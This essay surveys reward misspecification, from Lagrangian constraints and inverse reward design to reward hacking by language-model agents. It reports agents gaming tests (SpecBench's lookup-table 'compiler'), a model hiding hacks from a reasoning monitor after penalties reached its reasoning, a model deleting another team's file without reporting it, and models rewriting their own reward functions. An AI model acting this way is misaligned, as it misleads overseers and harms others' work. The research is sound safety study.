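The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty for each collision. The agent learns in the ordinary way with that penalty, and every so often the algorithm updates it:

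new λ = λ + η(J_C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a starting penalty of λ = 1 and η = 0.035. Suppose the limit is 25 collisions per episode and the agent averages 40. The new penalty is 1 + 0.035 × (40 − 25) = 1.525. The penalty keeps rising with each update while the average is above 25, and starts to fall once the average drops below 25.

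This rule tends to overshoot. If the average falls from 40 to 32 and then to 25, the penalty climbs to 1.77 and stays there, so it is highest just when the agent has reached the limit. The agent keeps becoming more cautious, the penalty falls, and collisions may then rise past the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with an update that also responds directly to the current excess and to how fast collisions are rising.

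The best policy within a limit may also be one that no fixed penalty can single out. In Russell and Norvig's grid, the no-risk policy averages 7.68 moves. A slightly riskier policy averages one move fewer but ends at the −1 exit in 1 run in 73 (1.4%). Suppose the designer wants as few moves as possible with at most a 1% chance of the −1 exit. If each move has a penalty of 1 and the −1 exit has a penalty λ larger than the good exit's, the no-risk policy is best when λ is above 73, and riskier policies are best when it is below. No value of λ makes a policy with a 1% risk the only best one. The solution is to choose between the two policies at random, using the riskier one in 73% of runs, for an average of 6.95 moves. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ may instead switch back and forth between them.

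Spoor and colleagues tested how well the method keeps to its limits on eight simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or stay below a speed. They set two limits per task and averaged ten runs for each. At the end of training, the average was over the limit in 4 of 16 cases with the simple update and in 7 of 16 with Stooke and colleagues' version, for which Spoor's team tried only one setting. Most were only slightly over, but in one case the average was 27.5 against a limit of 10. With constant penalties, which the team chose after training agents with 25 different values, the average was also over the limit in 7 of 16 cases. The automatic updates therefore did about as well as careful tuning, but neither method could guarantee that agents would stay within the limit.

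These figures describe the end of training, and an agent may break the limit far more often earlier in training. The algorithm can detect that the penalty is too low only after the agent collides, which is a much bigger problem on a real robot than in a simulator. The limit also applies to the average, so single episodes can go well over it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a newer update method that estimates disturbances during training and compensates for them. It oscillates less in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots.

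The designer also has to choose the limit, and an arbitrary choice can greatly reduce performance. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, agents trained with the simple update had an average return of 6.6 with a limit of 10 and 22.8 with a limit of 25. Roy and colleagues make the choice easier by stating limits as shares of time, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time", which a person can understand without having seen the task's numbers.

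*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints, concedes that a penalty is often the better description when the designer wants less of something but has no firm requirement. Scratches on a warehouse robot cost money to repair, so a penalty suits them. If the robot must hardly ever hit a person, the designer can state that directly as a limit rather than imply it with a penalty.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

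A constraint helps only with harms the designer has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the ones the designer forgot. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which she left out of the reward, and drives straight through it.

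Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the reward the designer chose, how likely each possible true reward is. The training maps had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains the designer's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't tell from that choice whether lava should be penalised.

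It then needs a cautious way to act on that uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1, a short route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes 10 steps and avoids it. The robot considers three values for lava equally likely:

| Value of crossing the lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| 0, as written | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
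| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that plans for the average of the possible rewards still crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, and it takes a longer route around the lava.

In the simplest simulated tests, this robot avoided the lava, while one that took the reward literally often did not. It also did better in a harder version that gave it only raw sensor readings, with no label for lava. The task became much more difficult when the robot first sorted what it saw into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

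Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything new, including things the engineer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would rather have the robot ask about new things. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it works only if something close to the true reward is among the reward functions it considers.

Many of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, which is the situation the method is meant for. But the method assumes that designers come close to the best reward for the layouts they have in mind, with errors in no particular direction. People who rate situations and forget that rewards add up make the same error repeatedly, so a robot that relies too heavily on their rewards will draw the wrong conclusion.

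*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) takes a related approach. It searches for test environments that are likely to reveal a fault in a driving reward, so that the designer can correct it before the robot is deployed. In tests with a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the flawed reward led the car to crash, a fault that a designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

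### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to design rewards by trial and error. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, then writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent with each reward, reports the results to the model, and asks it to revise the best reward. In one run where a robot arm had to press a button, the model wrote eight rewards. The agent trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

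*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots. The rewards they produce usually lead to much higher scores than human-written ones, but extra rounds of revision help less and less, because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly change the weights. The researchers tested 30 refinements, and only four clearly helped. Those four were simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the best version of an agent from its training run.

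Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their ratings of success agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

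Two raters, both involved in the research, are too few to measure how common such behaviour is. An odd gait may not matter if the designer only wants the robot to get somewhere, but a force of 3,000 newtons on a patient's arm is a failure whatever the designer's goal.

The language models were only partly at fault, because the human-written benchmark rewards used to measure success were also flawed. The researchers showed this by programming one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned about as much benchmark reward as the trained agents. A system that searches for high scores on such a benchmark will tend to find its loopholes, whether people or language models write the rewards used in training.

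Language models therefore design rewards at least partly as people do, adjusting the reward weights until a score goes up. It is less clear whether they share people's habit of rating situations one by one. The benchmark gives no figure comparable to the 53% from Booth and colleagues, because it scores trained agents, whereas they computed the optimal policy for each reward.

Some of the systems replace the benchmark's score with a second model that judges from videos whether the agent succeeded. The videos don't show how hard a robot is pressing, and in some the camera angle hid the result. The model scored those videos anyway, and the researchers found the problem only when they watched the videos themselves.

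## Do mistakes in simple environments predict failures in large AI systems?

On a small grid, a designer can compute the optimal policy for a written reward and see whether the agent would ever leave. Nobody can do that for a language model that writes software. The argument that small grids still have something to teach about such models rests on three premises:

- The fault lies in the written reward, so it does not depend on the size of the system that learns from it.
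- Stronger learners exploit the fault more fully.
- Developers still train large models with penalties and bonuses like those in the small examples.

Each premise is partly true, and the exceptions matter as much as the rule.

### Where the fault lies

In the three-cell corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering B, the rewards, the discount factor and the layout give shuttling a higher return than leaving. This holds whether the agent uses a table of six estimates or a network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

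Other failures depend on the learner. An unskilled agent may learn to crash even when heading for the goal is the optimal policy, and Braun's robot arm froze under a penalty that did not stop a better search method. A larger system that starts with more skill could avoid these failures, so the first premise applies only to misspecified rewards.

Large tasks give designers many chances to misspecify a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking to compression, in which a reward reduces the many things people care about to a simpler measure. A flexible model under strong training pressure then finds behaviour that scores well but differs from what people want in ways the measure doesn't capture. This explanation helps organise the evidence but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

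Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested directly whether a fault in a small grid also misleads a language model. They presented AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test grids from 2017, to language models as text. Several of the grids have an observed reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. One is a small version of the boat race, in which the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

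Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. During training, all four learned to step onto an arrow tile, step back and step on again. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for steady laps.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the grid. Its hidden score was 48.4, but its observed reward was 24.1, compared with 22 for stepping back and forth. The observed reward hardly distinguishes the two behaviours, whether they come from a language model or a tabular agent.

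### Whether stronger learners exploit it more fully

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known test of the second premise in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these simulations and paired each with a true reward that the agent never received.

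The rewards had three types of fault. A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives one too much or too little weight. A reward with an ontological fault, in the paper's terms, replaces the thing that matters with a different measure of the same idea. A reward with a scope fault measures the right thing in too small an area. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the agents' networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

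| Simulation | Fault in the written reward | Type | True reward fell | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No | No |
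| COVID-19 | Leaves out political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival with few shots, not points | Measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

When speed replaces commuting time as the reward, keeping a car off the highway can score better even though it lengthens the average journey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on a highway and one more is waiting to join from a ramp. If it joins, all 21 drive at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 keep driving at 30, and the average speed is higher, at 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. Over three kilometres, the average journey takes 111 seconds if the car joins immediately, but (20 × 100 + 700) / 21, or about 129 seconds, if it waits ten minutes first.

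In the simulation, agents with small networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so a designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen no downward trend.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, because a bigger network is not always more capable. They trained the Riverraid agent for longer, let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, and gave the COVID-19 agent more test results. The true reward tended to fall in each case. In Riverraid, it rose at first and fell only with further training. The same misweighted reward had done no harm there when the network grew.

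Checking whether the written and true rewards usually rise and fall together would not have helped much either. They were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent went on to exploit the difference between them.

These results support the second premise, with some reservations. The researchers deliberately wrote faulty rewards, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. What counts as a failure also depends on the true reward they chose. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more, though many patients would be glad to have it.

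Results also differed by type of fault. Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a fall as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but a penalty that is slightly too large or too small may be less dangerous than one for the wrong thing.

### How rarely a simplified reward is safe

Skalse and colleagues approached the question theoretically, asking when a designer can simplify a reward without reversing its ranking of any two policies. Such a reversal would make the simplified reward hackable.

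Ignoring small differences in value is sometimes safe. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to a householder, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, and the written reward gives 1 for each. The written reward and the householder's values never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the written reward is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), while the householder prefers the clean kitchen (3) to the other two rooms (2.5).

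Randomness makes safe cases much rarer. Leaving out the kitchen was safe when the householder valued all three rooms at 1 and the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Now let the robot clean a room on some days only:

| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic nine days in ten, always clean the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

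The written reward prefers the first policy and the householder prefers the second, so the pair has become hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any randomised policy, some change in policy will raise the expected return on the written reward while lowering it on the intended reward. There are two exceptions: when the rewards rank all policies identically, and when one of them treats all policies as equal. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. When two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that score well on the written reward. Potential-based shaping falls under the first exception.

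The theorem shows what can happen but little about how likely it is. One wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A designer can conclude from the theorem that a nearly correct reward is not guaranteed to be safe, but needs experiments to learn how much harm such a reward does.

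### Later tests with language models

The newer experiments seem at first to contradict Pan and colleagues. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and tests it could run any number of times. Hidden tests combined the features that the visible tests checked one at a time. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

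The researchers measure hacking by the gap between the two sets:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The gaps were worse on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

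The gap between visible and hidden test results is an imperfect measure of exploitation, because an agent that tries to build a working database but can't make its parts work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they are better at programming.

Two other tests suggest the same pattern. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models among those it trained to handle both images and text. When trained with the better of two rewards and clean data, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. The security firm Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of released models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the test scenarios and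 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Companies train their models differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability.

The two sets of results are compatible because they differ in which behaviour the written reward ranks highest. In the traffic simulation, stopping on the ramp scores better than merging, so an agent that gets better at raising its score ends up stopping there. In *SpecBench*, a program that meets the specification passes every visible test, so honest work gets the top score and cheating can only match it. A stronger model can do the honest work. The miniature boat race is similar, because laps score at least as much as stepping back and forth, and the most capable model tested there completed laps.

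The second premise therefore needs a condition. Greater capability makes matters worse when the exploit earns more than the intended behaviour, but it can help when the two earn about the same and the exploit is just easier to find.

### A step cost for a language model

Besides rewarding correct results, and sometimes exploration, developers of language models may add penalties for long answers or for using tools.

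How much a penalty matters depends partly on the training method. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

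Çağatan and Zhao used this method, with groups of four attempts, on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal on an island. Each step has a penalty of 1, and walking into the water ends the episode. Suppose the agent wanders for 50 steps in three attempts and walks into the water after five steps in the fourth. Counting only the step penalties, the returns are −50, −50, −50 and −5. The average is −38.75, so the fourth attempt's return is far above average, and training reinforces that attempt.

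The versions with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They also treated it as the goal, probably because both end the episode, so the step penalty was not the only cause. One run with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal, but other runs of the same size did not reach it reliably. The beginner that learned to crash failed in the same way. More capability sometimes fixed the problem, as one would expect of a failure of learning.

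### A tiny penalty on long answers

Dividing by the standard deviation has a surprising effect on small penalties. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.0001. The table shows the number GRPO uses to reinforce each of four answers of different lengths from the model.

| Length in tokens | All four correct | All four wrong | Only the longest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
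| 100 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.55 |
| 200 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| 300 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 400 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.73 |

Length hardly matters when only one answer is correct, because correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward. If all four are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and the division scales that difference up to full size. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same numbers in the first two columns.

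This is probably what the developer wants on problems the model can already solve, but on problems it can't solve yet, the same penalty teaches it to give shorter wrong answers. Without the penalty, a group of four wrong answers would have no effect on training. If a problem takes a long chain of reasoning to solve, the model is learning to stop before it reaches the solution. Some versions of the method leave out the division, so a tiny penalty stays tiny.

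Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi k1.5 (2025) describes a length reward with a partial safeguard. It compares each answer with the shortest and longest in the group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives λ, scaled by a weight. A wrong answer receives λ only if it is negative, so it never earns a bonus for being short. For the four lengths in the table, λ is 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. If all four answers are wrong, they receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Wrong answers of 100 and 200 tokens therefore score the same, but one of 400 tokens scores lower. Moonshot's team found that the length penalty could slow learning early on, so they trained without it at first and added it later.

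A penalty for using tools creates a threshold like the one in Russell and Norvig's grid. Suppose a model answers 70% of one type of question correctly from memory and 90% after a search. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, searching is worthwhile when its penalty is below 0.2. For questions that the model answers correctly 85% of the time from memory and 90% after a search, the penalty has to be below 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, the model would search in the first case and answer from memory in the second. Skipping the search may be sensible for trivia but not for medical questions, although the written reward is the same for both.

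### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a penalty rewards. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and the model loses 0.8 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut:

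| Behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Under the penalty, an agent earns more reward for being honest than for taking a shortcut it reveals in its reasoning, but it earns the most for taking a shortcut without revealing it. Similarly, the Roomba that drove backwards avoided a penalty that depended on its bumper detecting collisions.

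The measurements in Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, fit this account. Over the run, language about hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the run began with 100 hacks per batch of problems, and the number rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions. By the end there would be 126 hacks. The model would mention 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. On these assumptions, most of the drop in suspicious language came from the model writing less about the hacks it did mention. A developer who tracked that language would have seen it fall steeply while the model hacked more often.

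In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have grown anyway as the model improved. The run was also small and did not contribute to any released model.

### When the effect spreads

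When the corridor robot learns to shuttle between A and B, it does not become worse at anything else. But a language model, like other neural networks, uses the same parameters for everything it does, so rewarding one behaviour can also change behaviours the reward does not measure.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in training had led to other kinds of misbehaviour. A separate follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used coding problems with the same three loopholes. A program could redefine equality so that every comparison came out true, quit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to show a pass. Each of these earns the same full reward as solving the problem. The reward doesn't cover behaviour outside coding, so any change there is a side effect.

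In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, and successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The models learned from examples rather than rewards, and the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to spread from one to another.

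*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a case where hacking did not lead to severe misbehaviour, so the effect is not inevitable. One reader suggested that safety training alongside the rewards might prevent it. Small grids don't show whether hacking will lead to severe misbehaviour, so predictions based on them underestimate the trouble in large systems.

### Faults that are easy to see

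A common objection is that faults in toy environments are easy to spot and fix. A designer will notice a boat going in circles and can quickly change its reward.

A mistake in a simple environment is easy to see once somebody watches the agent. But even in the tiny grid used in Booth and colleagues' study, more than half of the rewards that designers submitted as finished were misspecified for some layouts. In a larger system, the evidence of a mistake may be in thousands of lines of code that nobody reads.

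Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically. They gave a detector one policy that people had judged acceptable, and had it flag other policies whose choices of action differed too much from that policy's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one (guessing would give 50%). The best result was 88.9%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. One of them scored 45.2% on the COVID-19 task, slightly worse than guessing.

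A fix can also seem to work when it hasn't, as happened with the penalty on written reasoning. Still, the 0.8% result in Gray Swan's tests suggests that developers can make at least the known kinds of cheating rare.

### Starting from human text

The agents in most small examples begin with random moves, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it might be expected to have learned that a boat race involves going round the course.

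Knowing the objective does help. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They withheld the objective in their other tests, so a model that went back and forth was not ignoring an instruction. Their grids are a harsh test because developers normally tell a model what they want.

But prior knowledge can also narrow the range of behaviours an agent tries. An agent that moves at random will eventually try many different ones. The language models immediately recognised the nearest source of reward and went for it. They never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce.

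Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. In a grid with a forbidden shortcut, the model explored more at first, then settled on the shortcut anyway. They also tried a bonus for varied word choices. It did not change the exploits at a weight of 0.01, and at 0.1 the model wrote nonsense. Varying single words is not the same as trying a different route, much as random steps rarely take a robot to the end of a long corridor.

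A model first trained on human text is therefore less likely to fail the way a beginner does, by crashing or freezing, but it may be more likely to settle early on a shortcut it recognises.

### Habits and goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent during training, by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward. Turner therefore objects to saying that an agent wants reward and concluding that a powerful enough agent will do whatever earns the most.

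An exploit therefore has to occur before training can reinforce it. A policy can be optimal under the written reward and still never appear, because the agent never tries anything like it. Likewise, the Q-learning robot that has never reached the exit can't have been reinforced for reaching it.

The objection doesn't apply to most of the failures described so far. The robot can learn to shuttle for a bonus without any concept of reward, because training makes well-rewarded moves more frequent. The objection does weaken the stronger claim that the optimal policy for a written reward reveals what a model will aim for in use, when it receives no reward. The optimal policy shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but researchers have to measure how far the model has moved in that direction.

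### From tests to deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that such examples carry over to systems in real use. They argue that a system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage, and the organisation would redesign or drop it.

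Careful organisations do behave this way, which is a good reason to doubt that they would put an agent that fails in a boat-racing game in charge of a port. But early testing works only if the tests can reveal the fault. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the small networks would have passed and the larger ones failed. In *SpecBench*, the agents scored almost the same on the visible tests.

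Gray Swan's scenarios show misbehavior that remains in released models. In one that Faisal describes, a model had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The damage is small, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the worry behind such tests, which is that a model that cheats when little is at stake will do worse things when the stakes are higher.

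Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about the evidence, however, because nearly all of it comes from grids, simulations and tasks that researchers built with a loophole in them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in less than 1% of trials. Further training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The review concludes that models clearly can do such things, but that it is not yet known whether they would under natural conditions.

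### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

All of these arguments concern faulty rewards. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward, and no check on the reward would reveal the problem.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to reach the wrong place.

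During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward in every level, so nothing the agent experienced could favour one over the other. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a similar problem, in which the training maps contained no lava.

The corridor has this gap too. "Always move right" is the optimal policy when the exit is beyond C, but a robot can learn it without learning anything about exits. If the designer later moves the exit to the left of A, the robot still walks to C and bumps into the right-hand wall for the rest of the episode, even though its reward was correct throughout.

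The remedy is to change the training levels rather than the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Çağatan and Zhao found a language model that also behaved well for a bad reason. In one of their grids, a tile marked "I" may switch the agent off, and the hidden score rewards an agent that does not try to avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and when the tile switched it off, it concluded that it had picked the item up. The model might have avoided the tile if the symbol had been different.
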